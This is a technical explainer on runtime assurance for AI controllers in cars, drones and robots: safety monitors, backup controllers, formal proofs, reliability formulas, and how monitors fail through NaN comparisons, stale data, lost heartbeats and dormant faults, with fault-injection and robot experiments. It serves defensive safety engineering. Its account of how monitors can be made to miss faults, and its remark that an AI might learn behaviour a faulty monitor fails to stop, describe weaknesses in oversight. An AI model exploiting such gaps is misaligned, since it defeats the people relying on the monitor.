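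Suppose A is 1 metre per second squared, the car must stop within 100 metres of its starting point, and the monitor checks once a second. The AI may continue while the car has gone no further than 40.5 metres and is travelling at no more than 10 metres per second. In the worst case, the car accelerates at the full rate and just passes a check after 9 seconds, at 40.5 metres and 9 metres per second. By the next check, it has reached 50 metres and 10 metres per second. Braking takes another 50 metres, so the car stops exactly at the 100-metre limit.

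Slagel and colleagues report that the proof work was crucial in discovering a limit on the time between checks, which is 10 seconds with these figures. The limit is easy to overlook because their formula gives a reasonable-looking position threshold of 2 metres even if the monitor checks every 12 seconds. With that interval, the car could pass the check at the start, accelerate for 12 seconds and stop at 144 metres.

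The example establishes safety but not good performance. The backup takes over from the AI at the first check beyond 40.5 metres, however slowly the car is moving, so the AI never drives the second half of the road. A rule based on stopping distance, like the one for the double integrator, would let the AI drive a slow car much further.

Slagel, White and colleagues added rules for returning control in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* and applied the framework to three drone examples. In one, a fixed-wing aircraft must stay inside a circular airspace. The AI flies the aircraft within an inner circle, and the backup takes over in the surrounding ring, turning the aircraft and flying it back to the centre. The proof requires the ring to be at least as wide as the distance flown between checks plus two turning radii. For an aircraft with a top speed of 28 metres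 per second, a turning radius of 140 metres and one check a second, the ring must be at least 308 metres wide.

If the monitor can return control to the AI, the safety proof must also show that M holds at every return. A separate theorem shows that the backup can restore the conditions for the AI to continue, but not that it always will. This theorem is weaker than the safety theorem because it establishes only that some run of the program regains M, whereas the safety theorem covers every run.

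A certifier should compare the software with the proof files, which NASA publishes, rather than with the printed paper, because two of the paper's formulas are wrong. One is from another of the drone examples, in which one drone follows another and must not come too close. Suppose their speeds can differ by up to 10 metres per second, the follower brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks every half-second. The follower can close 5 metres before the next check and 25 while braking, so the monitor must act 30 metres before the follower gets too close. The printed formula gives 24.75 metres, and it gives a smaller distance the less often the monitor checks. The other is the formula for the car's position threshold, which subtracts a time from a speed and is right only when A is 1. A sound proof could not use either formula as a general rule, so the checked files presumably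 contain different ones.

### Monitors generated from specifications

The PVS proof is about a model of the monitor, not its code. Other tools generate the code from a specification, a precise statement of what the monitor must check. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues argue in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems* that each handwritten monitor needs specialised code that is tricky to validate. A specification is shorter and easier to review, and engineers can validate the generator separately and reuse it.

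R2U2 is one such tool, first designed for a NASA experimental aircraft with a 13-foot wingspan. Its specifications use a temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events. One flight rule required the aircraft to reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a take-off command:

□((cmd = takeoff) → ♢[0,40] (alt ≥ 600))

The square means "always" and the diamond means "at some point", here within 40 seconds. The time limit makes the rule possible to monitor. Without it, no finite flight could break the rule, because the aircraft could still climb later. R2U2 can turn such formulas into circuits on a configurable chip. On NASA's humanoid robot Robonaut2, the chip monitored sensor values passing over the control bus. Engineers have also prepared a software version for the Lunar Gateway space station.

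In RTLola, engineers define new data streams from streams of sensor readings. For example, a two-line specification counts the altitude readings above 600. To update the count, the monitor needs only the new reading and the previous count, so its memory use never grows. An average over the last five seconds of a sensor that reports ten times a second needs room for about 50 readings. The RTLola tools calculate these memory bounds before the monitor runs, so engineers can rule out a monitor that would run out of memory in flight.

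The specification also sets when each calculation runs, either when particular data arrive or at fixed intervals. How long the calculation takes depends on the processor, so engineers still have to show that it finishes in time. RTLola can produce a hardware design for a configurable chip or a program in Rust. The Rust program comes with annotations that let a separate verification tool check that the code matches the specification.

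*Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, by Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues, examines RTLola for an air taxi that must avoid other aircraft. Many aircraft broadcast their positions, but a broadcast can be wrong or forged, so the monitor compares the broadcast position with the one measured by the air taxi's own surveillance sensor. The two must agree within a quarter of a nautical mile in distance and 200 feet in altitude, and the measurements must be taken no more than 250 milliseconds apart. The monitor must repeat the comparison every ten seconds. Requirements like these translate almost line by line into a specification, which makes it easier to trace each piece of code back to the requirement it implements.

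Specifications are also useful before flight. Schirmer and colleagues describe work at Toyota in which a monitor scores each simulated run by how far it stayed from breaking a rule. Engineers then change the simulation to lower the score until they find a failure.

A monitor generated from a specification can still check the wrong condition. The take-off rule, for example, detects a failed climb only when the 40 seconds are up, which may be too late for a backup to help. Engineers need both a proof like the PVS one, to show that the condition triggers early enough, and a tool like RTLola, to show that the code implements the condition.

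### What remains outside the proof

Even with both, several things can go wrong that neither proof covers:

- Requirement: PVS can prove that the car stops a distance D from the wall, but not that D is large enough or that the wall is the only hazard.
- Machine model: the braking proof assumes deceleration at A, which a wet road may not allow.
- Arithmetic: PVS reasons about exact numbers, while computers round them. A 32-bit number that stores a position in metres from the Earth's centre can change only in steps of half a metre. NASA lists a separate tool, PRECiSA, for analysing rounding errors.
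- Compiler: the annotations in RTLola's output concern the Rust program. A compiler then translates it into machine code and could introduce a fault.
- Processor: the proof assumes a check at least every τ and correct calculation. An overloaded or faulty processor may provide neither.
- Sensors: the readings may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, cite a 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor algorithm for removing spikes from angle-of-attack readings.

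A certifier therefore cannot treat a proved monitor as certainly correct. The remaining doubt has to enter the safety calculation somehow.

### The "possibly perfect" monitor

Littlewood and Rushby suggest expressing the doubt as the probability that the monitor is imperfect. They call a monitor perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. The idea came from the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main shutdown system has about 100,000 lines of code, and assessors required it to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. A second, hard-wired system is so simple that it might have no design faults. The reactor shuts down if either system calls for it.

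Let p_A be the probability that the complex system fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple one is imperfect. Then

probability that both fail on a demand ≤ p_A × p_B

Multiplying two ordinary failure rates would be wrong, because a demand that is hard for one program is often hard for the other. To avoid this problem, Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect simple system fails whenever the complex one does, so hard demands cannot make the result any worse. Perfection is also a property of the simple system as a whole and does not change from one demand to the next. If p_A and p_B are known, a failure of the complex system on one demand therefore gives no information about whether the simple one is perfect.

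In practice nobody knows p_A and p_B, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. For example, failures of the complex system in testing may suggest that the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a separate probability C, and assume that both systems fail if the doubts are justified:

probability of failure on a demand ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

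P_A and P_B are now the assessor's estimates assuming no shared fault exists. Littlewood and Rushby consider 1 in 100,000 plausible for C, 1 in 1,000 for P_A and 1 in 100 for P_B. Multiplying P_A by P_B gives 1 in 100,000, and adding C brings the total to about 2 in 100,000. Statistical testing can support the estimate of P_A. The evidence for P_B comes mainly from proof and analysis, together with tests that find no failures.

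For a monitor that watches a working controller, the formula uses rates:

rate of missed detections ≤ M₁ + F_A × P_B

F_A is the rate at which the controller would cause harm without the monitor, and M₁ is the rate of failures from parts that the controller and monitor share, such as sensors. If F_A is the demand rate from the hazard budget and P_B, the chance that the monitor is imperfect, is 1 in 1,000, the second term equals the budget's figure for missed detections. Unlike the measured miss rate in that budget, P_B doesn't depend on which mistakes the AI makes, because a perfect monitor misses none of them. After retraining the AI, engineers would have to measure F_A again but could keep P_B.

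However, that reasoning is weaker if developers train the AI with the monitor running, because the AI might learn behaviour that a faulty monitor fails to stop. F_A would then be higher if the monitor were imperfect. The formula also leaves out failures of the backup, which the hazard budget includes.

Unneeded takeovers need a separate calculation, because a monitor can cause one at any time, not only on a demand:

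rate of unneeded takeovers ≤ M₂ + F_B × P_B2

P_B2 is the probability that the monitor has a fault that can trigger an unneeded takeover, F_B is the rate of such takeovers if it does, and M₂ covers shared parts. Littlewood and Rushby multiply the rate of missed detections and the rate of unneeded takeovers by the loss each causes, then add the results. If an unneeded takeover is dangerous, P_B2 may have to be as low as 1 in a million. But if testing shows that F_B is around 1 in 1,000, a P_B2 of around 1 in 1,000 may be enough.

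The formula omits takeovers that the rule itself calls for. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of a faulty data bus. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, but the monitor reset the bus, and the pilots' main instruments went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as its designers had specified, so a proof of its code would not have prevented the reset. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that how well a monitored condition matches the real danger is a matter of reliability, not perfection. For the same reason, designers cannot claim perfection for the whole chain from image to decision if the monitor relies on a neural network's reading of a camera image.

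Shared parts can also dominate the result. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that P_A and P_B might each reach 1 in 10,000, for a product of 1 in 100 million. But assessors may be unwilling to put C below 1 in 100,000, and the total can never be lower than C. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their feed tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. An independent device could detect low fuel, but the warning computer used its signal only if both fuel-control computers had failed. One of those computers could no longer send commands to the pumps, yet the system still rated it the healthier of the two. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which could have given an earlier warning with few false alarms. They argue that good design can make M₁ much smaller than C, but a certifier would want evidence of that for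 each shared part.

The probability of imperfection is also hard to interpret, since a particular monitor either has a fault or does not. Littlewood and Rushby imagine drawing the program at random from all those that the same development process might have produced. On this view, a P_B of 1 in 1,000 is the chance that the monitor has a fault, not the fraction of demands it misses. There is a 999 in 1,000 chance that it never misses one. Every vehicle with the same software would share a fault, so the average risk may be acceptable even though the worst case is a whole fleet without protection. If final assessment finds even one fault, the monitor can no longer be claimed to be perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby would have the engineers replace it entirely.

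Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, handle the linked beliefs differently, by multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90 per cent confident of the same for p_B, can be 85 per cent confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million demands. The rule does not assume that the beliefs are independent, but it leaves a 15 per cent chance that the failure rate is higher, with no limit on how much higher. The result therefore cannot go straight into a hazard budget, which needs an average rate.

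The largest practical difficulty is finding a value for P_B. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but they acknowledge that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities and that they had little idea what values assessors would choose.

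## What happens when the monitor itself fails

A monitor with a proved rule and verified code still depends on a processor, a power supply and sensors, any of which can fail while the machine is running. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists stale information, incorrect thresholds and interrupted service among the ways monitors fail, and recommends specifying the failure behaviour in advance. The main decision is what should control the machine once the monitor can no longer determine whether the AI is safe.

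### Which controller should take over

If the monitor fails and no pilot is aboard, the backup should normally take over. Suppose a drone's monitor stops working half an hour before landing. If the AI causes one demand per 1,000 hours, as in the earlier hazard budget, flying on without a monitor carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of harm. If a backup that lands at once fails 1 time in 10,000, handing over cuts the risk to a fifth. But with only three minutes left, the risk of flying on is 1 in 20,000, so letting the AI finish is safer. Engineers therefore have to use a hazard analysis of each phase of operation to decide whether the backup should take over.

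The right response to a monitor failure is different when a competent human is already flying, because the pilot seldom needs the monitor and a recovery based on faulty data could cause a crash. Hobbs and colleagues report that the F-16's ground-collision system must not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed.

A human can also serve as the backup. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a proposed test flight in which a neural network flies an aircraft into formation with a safety pilot aboard. If the RTA system cannot produce a safe command, it sends an error signal, and the control selector automatically gives the pilot control. A separate monitor, which checks limits such as airspeed and angle of attack, can make the same switch.

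Aviation has long relied on such handovers. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, point out that as automation replaces crew members, it must also take over handling its own failures.

Disconnecting the AI is seldom enough. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) note in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that a design with a monitor but no backup assumes that losing the monitored function is less serious than letting it malfunction. That may be true of a robot that can stop where it is, but an aircraft still needs something to fly it after the AI is disconnected.

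### Permission that expires

A designer can connect the monitor to the switch in two ways. In the first, the AI stays in control until the monitor sends an alarm. If the monitor loses power, it sends no alarm, and the AI continues unsupervised. In the second, the AI stays in control only while the monitor keeps renewing the AI's permission. If the monitor stops, the permission expires and the switch selects the backup. The second design is safer whenever the backup is the right fallback.

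*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies the same principle to individual commands. The planner's command reaches the car only if it belongs to a set of admissible commands. Otherwise, the car receives a safe command that keeps it in its lane and slows it down.

The program that decides whether the AI controller may stay in control should renew the permission itself, after finishing its calculation, because a separate timer could keep renewing it after the program had frozen. Each renewal message also needs a new number so that the switch does not accept an old message as a new one. The timer that ends the permission has to run on hardware that keeps working when the monitor's processor stops.

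Longer permissions use more of the margin budget. The double integrator's monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and looks one period ahead. If it fails just after a check and the permission lasts one period, the backup takes over while the machine is still in the safe set. If the permission lasts two periods, the monitor must look two periods ahead, so in the example run the backup takes over at 1.2 seconds instead of 1.3.

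The longer permission tolerates one lost message. If one message in a million goes missing, a one-period permission causes an unneeded takeover about every 28 hours. With a two-period permission, a takeover requires two losses in a row, which would happen about once in 28 million hours if losses were independent. But losses often come in bursts, so engineers need to measure how long the gaps last.

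### When the evaluation model returns no valid number

Computers store a special value called "not a number" when a calculation has no valid answer, such as zero divided by zero. Any further arithmetic with this value usually gives "not a number" again, so one bad speed reading can make the whole evaluation model h invalid. The effect then depends on how the programmer wrote the switching rule:

- "Switch to the backup if h is below the threshold."
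- "Let the AI continue only if h is at or above the threshold. Otherwise, use the backup."

The two rules are equivalent for ordinary numbers. But every ordering or equality comparison with "not a number" is false, as Gilot, Bergström and Darulova (2026) explain in *Verifying Floating-Point Programs in Stainless*. If h is "not a number", the first rule's test, "h is below the threshold", is false, so the monitor does nothing and the AI keeps control. The second rule's test, "h is at or above the threshold", is also false, so the backup takes over.

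Hobbs and colleagues' general switching equation has the first form, selecting the backup if the danger condition holds and the AI otherwise. Correcting the reversed inequality described in the last section would not fix this. The algorithm later in their paper has the safer form.

Gilot and colleagues found the same weakness in ordinary software. One function shortens a vector if its length exceeds a limit. If the limit is "not a number", the comparison is false and the function returns the vector at full length. Another function, from a widely used data-processing program, can produce "not a number" from finite inputs, because a very large input overflows to infinity and the program then multiplies infinity by zero. Their verification tool finds such cases by requiring a proof that both values in every comparison are valid numbers.

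Writing the rule the second way does not catch every bad value. If a faulty sensor reports an infinite distance to the obstacle and a normal speed, h is infinite, which is above any threshold, and the AI continues. The monitor must also check that each input is finite and physically possible. A monitor that takes the lowest h from several safety rules can still miss a fault, because some minimum functions ignore "not a number" and return the lowest valid value. Some compiler settings also optimize code as if invalid numbers never occur, which may turn the safe comparison into the unsafe one, so engineers need to test the compiled program as well as read the source code.

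Rounding can also reverse a comparison when h is very close to the threshold. For a robot that must avoid obstacles, the usual remedy, described in *HELIX* (2026), is to add a margin larger than the possible rounding error. The margin enlarges the area the robot treats as unsafe, so it can cause false alarms.

### Other faults and how to respond to them

Fenn and colleagues describe a method that searches for software faults using five guidewords, which cover messages that never arrive, arrive when they should not, arrive early, arrive late or contain the wrong value. They note that losing a function is usually easier to detect than getting a wrong result from it. A monitor's most dangerous fault is giving permission when it should refuse, because everything appears to be working.

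The table gives typical responses for a machine with no pilot.

| Fault | How to detect it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Stale or frozen data | Check the sensor's own time stamps, and whether readings change as the machine moves | Use another sensor, or a backup that does not need the reading |
| Lost heartbeat | No message from the monitor within the time limit | Let the AI's permission expire |
| Missed deadline | A timer outside the late program | Discard the late result and use the backup |
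| Solver without an answer | Check the solver's status and test its result separately | Follow a stored plan or a fixed manoeuvre |
| Arithmetic exception | Check that the inputs and h are finite and plausible | Refuse permission |
| Stuck switch | Compare what the actuators receive with what the selected controller sent | Cut off the AI's commands by a second route |
| Backup not ready | Run the backup continuously and check its output | End the journey early while the AI still works |

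A monitor can also fail because its data has frozen. The car in the first section needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If its distance reading freezes at 40 metres, the monitor will keep calculating a margin of 15 metres, but the car will use up that margin in 0.75 seconds. A time stamp may not reveal the fault, because software that forwards the old reading may give it a new stamp. The monitor can instead compare the distance with the speed. At 20 metres per second, the reading should fall by 2 metres every 0.1 seconds, so a reading that stays the same is suspect. This check cannot work when the car is stationary.

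Readings taken at different moments can also mislead a monitor, because together they can describe a state the machine was never in. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues therefore require the lead aircraft to sample every part of its position report at the same time. The lead aircraft checks that each value is reasonable before sending it, and the following aircraft checks each value again when it receives the report.

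**Lost heartbeat.** A heartbeat is a regular message showing that a component is still running. *TALOS (Total Automation of LabVIEW Operations for Science)* (2024) describes control software for an automated physics experiment in which the supervising programs on different computers exchange heartbeats. If the latest one is too old, the whole system enters a safe mode in which everything idles. The system also checks that the computers can still reach the shared abort signal. An aircraft could use the same detection method but would need a different response.

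If the monitor misses its deadline, its answer describes a state the machine has already left, so the switch should ignore it. The limit on the age of readings must also match the age assumed in the margin budget. If engineers allowed for readings up to 0.1 seconds old, an older reading is a fault even if its value is correct.

If a monitor or backup relies on an optimisation solver, the system must treat it as a refusal when the solver reports that no safe command exists or runs out of time. An unfinished optimisation may still return a command, but that command may break the safety limits. The machine needs a plan that it checked earlier, as in Black-Box Simplex, and that still applies to its present position.

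If the switch sticks on the AI's side, the AI stays in control even when the monitor orders a takeover. A second switch in series can block the AI's commands, but it can also fail and cause an unneeded takeover. The design must also keep the two controllers from driving the actuators at once and ensure that one of them always does. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) cites the aviation standard's requirement for exactly one source of output at all times.

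**The backup may not be ready.** It may need time to start up, or its own sensor may have failed. Brat and Pai also recommend that the backup's availability match how critical the protection is. An unready backup is an exception to the rule of withdrawing the AI's permission, because doing so would put a controller that isn't working in charge. If there is no second backup, the safest course may be for the AI to slow down and stop, or land, while it is still working properly.

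### Common causes and isolation

If one fault disables both the AI and its protection, the system can neither detect the failure nor respond to it. Brat and Pai recommend that whatever makes the monitored function fail should not also disable the monitor or the backup. They ask for as much independence as possible, since complete independence is rarely practical.

Suppose the AI causes a demand on the monitor once per 1,000 hours, and the monitor is out of action 1/10,000 of the time. If the two are independent, unprotected demands occur once in 10 million hours. If both controllers and the monitor share a power supply that fails once in 100,000 hours and leaves the machine uncontrolled, the power supply causes harm 100 times as often as unprotected demands do.

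Shared software can create the same kind of link. AI systems usually process sensor data before passing it to the neural network. Fenn and colleagues warn that a monitor using the same processed data depends on software that engineers have checked less rigorously than the monitor itself. Engineers can either hold the shared software to a higher standard or give the monitor its own path from the sensors.

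One argument against giving the monitor separate sensors, cited by Fenn and colleagues, is that the AI's perception will usually be better equipped, so a monitor with a simpler sensor may miss things the AI can see. A separate sensor is most useful when it reliably measures something basic, such as the distance to the nearest object.

Running the monitor on separate hardware does not help if the monitor and the AI share a wrong model of the machine. If developers trained the AI in a simulator that overestimates braking on wet roads, and the monitor uses the same braking figure, the AI will drive too close to the car ahead and the monitor will allow it. Only independent measurements of the brakes would reveal the mistake.

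### A worked case on one chip

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa isolated an AI from its monitor on a single computer. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety in deep-learning-powered autonomous systems* describes how they used a hypervisor, a layer of software that divides a computer's processor cores, memory and devices between separate operating systems. The AI ran under Linux in one part, and the monitor, the backup and the software that drives the motors ran in the other.

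Their first machine was an inverted pendulum on a rotating arm. The AI had no direct access to the pendulum's sensors or motor. The protected part sent it the measured state and collected its proposed command. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor checked whether the backup could still recover the pendulum and whether the AI's latest command was fresh, so the backup would take over if the AI's Linux program froze or ran late. When the researchers disturbed the pendulum and the neural network began to lose control of it, the backup took over, steadied the pendulum and later returned control to the network.

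In 10,000 measurements, sending the state to the AI and getting a command back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The control period was 4 milliseconds, so the slowest case left a margin of about 0.02 milliseconds. These measurements don't guarantee a maximum, which would require a formal timing analysis. The freshness check makes an occasional late command tolerable, but frequent late commands would prevent the AI from controlling the system much of the time.

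The pendulum's monitor tests the present state instead of predicting the next one, the same mistake that made the double integrator hit the obstacle. Nesti and colleagues say that a guarantee requires the prediction. They left it out because timing was tight and their estimate of the safe set was cautious, and they saw no failures from this cause in their experiments.

The second machine was a wheeled rover in a corridor, with a laser scanner that measured distances ten times a second. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then triggered a stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. In another run, they imitated an attack by doubling the neural network's speed commands. The monitor reduced the speed where necessary, and the rover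 finished its 20-metre course without an emergency stop.

These tests show that the monitor can contain bad commands from the AI, but not whether an attacker could get from the AI's part of the chip into the monitor's, because the simulated attack only changed the AI's output. Even with isolation, some faults could still affect both the AI and the monitor, because they share one chip and, on the rover, the same laser scanner. Nesti and colleagues recommend a check for sensor faults but did not build one.

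They also did not test a failure of the protected part, which contains the monitor, the backup and the motor software. A crash there would disable all three. A certifier would probably want a separate timer that stops the rover's motors if that part stops responding. Three of the seven authors have ties to the company that makes the hypervisor, which is another reason for independent tests.

### Faults that nobody notices

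A monitor that seldom has to act can be broken for a long time before anyone notices. Engineers call this a dormant fault. Requiring the monitor to keep renewing the AI controller's permission to operate exposes a monitor that has stopped, but not one that always grants permission.

Let λ be the rate at which dormant faults occur and T the time between tests. At time t after a successful test, the chance that the monitor is broken is about λt, as long as this is small. It rises steadily from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, so its average is

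mean unavailability ≈ λT/2

If such a fault occurs once in 100,000 hours and engineers test the monitor every 100 hours, the mean unavailability is 0.00001 × 100 / 2 = 0.0005, so the monitor would be broken on about 1 demand in 2,000. With one demand per 1,000 hours, this adds one missed detection per 2 million hours, half the rate allowed in the earlier hazard budget for missed detections from all causes. Testing every 10 hours would cut this added rate to a tenth. If the monitor went untested for 10,000 hours, it would be broken for about 5 per cent of that time on average.

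These figures assume that every test finds every fault. Suppose the test finds only 90 per cent of them, and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul every 10,000 hours. The detectable faults then contribute 0.00045 and the hidden ones 0.005, for a total about eleven times the original figure. Improving the test would reduce this total more than testing more often, which would have little effect.

A good test covers the whole chain from sensor to actuators. Engineers present the sensor with a dangerous situation, or feed in a false reading as close to the sensor as they can, then confirm that the actuators receive the backup's command. This test would cause a real takeover if the machine were moving, so engineers usually have to run it before a journey. During operation, the monitor can still evaluate an invented dangerous state from time to time and confirm that it would refuse permission.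 This checks the calculation but not the switch to the backup. The design must also ensure that a test result never controls the machine.

### Testing with deliberate faults

In a fault-injection campaign, engineers cause faults on purpose and record what happens. They first write down each fault, where and when they will introduce it, how long it will last, the response they expect, and the deadline for that response. They then run the same scenario with and without the fault, so that any difference comes from the fault.

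The timing of a fault can decide the result. In the double integrator's example run, suppose the position reading freezes while the speed reading stays correct:

| Position reading freezes at | Monitor switches at | Where the machine stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1.7 s | 1.14 past the obstacle |
| 1.1 s | 1.4 s | 0.21 past |
| 1.2 s | 1.3 s | 0.06 short |

The fault is harmless if it begins at 1.2 seconds but causes a collision at 1.1 seconds. On a long journey, most randomly timed faults would occur far from any obstacle and end before they mattered, so injecting faults at random times could make a poor monitor look good. Engineers need to concentrate injections just before takeovers and vary the timing in small steps.

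In the same set-up, the monitor can detect the fault by comparing successive positions with the speed. At 1.2 seconds, the machine should have moved 0.115 since 1.1 seconds, but its position reading has not changed. Braking at that point stops it 0.31 short of the obstacle. But if each position reading can be wrong by 0.1, two readings can differ by 0.2 from noise alone, so the monitor cannot confirm the fault until 1.3 seconds, the last check at which braking can still stop the machine in time.

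Engineers can also inject faults into a program's numbers. *FlowFPX* (2024) describes a tool that inserted "not a number" values into software for simulating moving bodies. One of these values reached a "less than" comparison, which returned an ordinary "false", so an inner loop never ran and the outer loop could not finish its work. The damage was slight because the program was already trying to stop, but the same mechanism could prevent a monitor from issuing its takeover command.

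Hardware faults can have similar effects. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports that a flipped bit in a network's calculations can directly produce "not a number". The study counts these detectable errors separately from silent ones, where the network gives a wrong answer without warning. It assumes that detected errors reduce availability but not safety. For a vehicle, that assumption holds only if the response to a detected error is safe.

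A fault-injection campaign should measure how often the system detects the fault, how long detection takes, whether the machine stays inside the constraint set, and how often the response causes an unneeded takeover. If 300 independent injections produce no unsafe outcome, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of similar faults would lead to one. If such faults occur once in 100,000 hours, unsafe outcomes should occur less than once in 10 million hours.

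This conclusion depends heavily on what counts as "similar". A campaign cannot measure how often faults occur in service, and it does not cover faults that nobody listed. Testing combinations quickly becomes impractical, since 100 single faults make 4,950 pairs even before engineers vary the timing. If the simulator uses the same wrong model of the brakes as the monitor, no run will reveal the mistake.

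### When the protective response causes harm

Each extra check can raise false alarms, which cause unneeded takeovers, and the harm from these counts towards the hazard budget. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that a fail-safe manoeuvre can itself cause a collision when other road users do not behave as expected. Nesti and colleagues could reasonably treat a needless stop as a loss of performance for a slow rover in a corridor, but a needless stop on a motorway can injure people.

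Suppose a car has a check that wrongly reports a monitor failure once per 1,000 hours, and that 1 in 1,000 of the resulting emergency stops injures someone. The check then causes one injury per million hours. Suppose also that the monitor really fails once per 100,000 hours and that, without the check, each failure would last half an hour on average, until a test before the next trip found it. If the monitor is needed to trigger the backup once per 1,000 hours, these failures would lead to harm only once per 200 million hours, so the check would cause 200 times as much harm as it prevented.

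A gentler response can reverse the result. The car could slow down gradually and stop on the hard shoulder, which the review of contingency planning cites as an example of a minimal risk condition. For this car, the check would be worth having if fewer than 1 in 200,000 of these stops caused harm. Engineers can reserve emergency braking for faults that occur when an obstacle is nearby.

Redundant monitors can also reduce needless takeovers. If either of two monitors can renew the AI's permission, one can stop without interrupting the journey, but a monitor stuck on "allow" keeps the AI in control even when the other withholds permission. If both must agree, the working monitor can still trigger a takeover when the other is stuck on "allow", but either one can cause a needless takeover by stopping. Three monitors with a majority vote can tolerate one random hardware fault of either kind, but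 not a design error that all three share.

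## What simulations and robot experiments have found

Fault injection shows how a monitor responds to faults that its engineers thought of. Researchers have also run complete systems, with a primary controller, a monitor and a backup, and measured how often they stayed safe and how much performance they lost. Most of these experiments were simulations. The most recent, by Jäger and colleagues in October 2026, tested the system first on the equations used in the proof and finally on a real robot.

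### A delivery robot with two backups

The robot has two driven wheels and must stay within 1 metre of its path, a limit chosen for delivering parcels along pavements. Its backup steers towards a point a little way ahead on the path. Jäger and colleagues searched 24 versions of this backup, and verifying one version took about 100 minutes of computing. They kept two versions, a fast one that drives at 1.5 metres per second and a slow one that drives at 1 metre per second but can recover from more states.

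The monitor assembles its safe set from pieces prepared for different path curvatures, keeping only the states that are safe for every bend the robot might meet during a recovery. The AI stays in control if either backup could recover from the state that the AI's command would lead to. Otherwise, the backup that most recently passed this test takes over. During the recovery, the monitor can switch to a quicker backup once the robot is in that backup's safe set.

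In the first simulation, Jäger and colleagues used an ordinary path follower as the primary controller and reversed its steering for three seconds in every run. They tested each set-up on 1,000 random paths.

| Backups available | Average distance from path at takeover | Average recovery time | Greatest distance in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow only | 0.41 m | 2.8 s | 0.98 m |
| Fast only | 0.39 m | 2.3 s | 0.96 m |
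| Both | 0.44 m | 2.5 s | 0.97 m |

Using both backups instead of only the fast one let the primary controller stray 12 per cent further before a takeover, and recovery took only slightly longer.

The second simulation used Gazebo, a robotics simulator, and added wheel slip, gyroscope noise and position updates that arrived only once a second. Under these conditions, the monitor had to look ten control periods ahead instead of one. On the real robot, only a lookahead of fifteen periods worked in every test.

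The tests on the real robot also made the second backup look less useful. With a look-ahead of ten periods, the robot stayed within its limit in all 45 takeovers by the fast backup alone and all 41 by the slow one alone, but broke it in 3 of 43 when both were available. Jäger and colleagues traced these violations to switches to the fast backup during a recovery. The numbers are small, and if the second backup made no difference, there would still be about a 1 in 28 chance that all three violations fell in the tests with both backups. But the explanation is plausible, because each switch between backups is another decision that relies on the simplified model.

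Recovery also took longer when the backup took over late. On the tightest circle, the slow backup took an average of 24.5 seconds to recover with a look-ahead of one period, and 2.8 seconds with a look-ahead of fifteen. Each backup, tested alone, recovered faster with the longer look-ahead on all three circles. The AI can therefore regain control sooner when the backup takes over earlier.

In the outdoor test mentioned earlier, the primary controller was a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. The monitor intervened three times in the three runs, for about a second at most, not counting takeovers caused by breaks in the path data at the start and end. Nobody knows whether those three takeovers were needed. The runs show that the monitor mostly leaves a competent network alone, but they provide little evidence of whether it would stop a bad one.

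The monitor's decision times, given earlier, come from 81,749 decisions on the circular courses. The slowest decision took 147 times as long as the average, and Jäger and colleagues say this gap needs a formal timing analysis.

### Making the monitor less cautious

Jäger and colleagues finish their safety analysis before the robot moves. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) lets the safe set grow while the machine runs. Its safety rules can also include deadlines, written in temporal logic.

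In a simple example of the method, a single quantity x must stay between −3 and 8. The initial safe set runs from −1 to 2, and the primary controller tries to raise x as high as possible. When it proposes a command that would raise x to 4, the monitor calculates what the backup would do from there. It finds that the backup would bring x back into the safe set without breaking a rule, so it adds the new states to the set and allows the command.

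The calculation fails at 6 because the backup has a gap in its rules and would let x keep rising. The software then searches for a short sequence of commands to fix this, finds that two "down" commands bring x back to 4, and adds them to the backup. After one more repair, the safe set reaches 8.

The proof covers these changes because the software checks every addition before using it. But a repair alters the backup, which is supposed to be the trusted part. A certifier would have to trust the program that finds and checks the repairs, and that program is much more complicated than the original backup.

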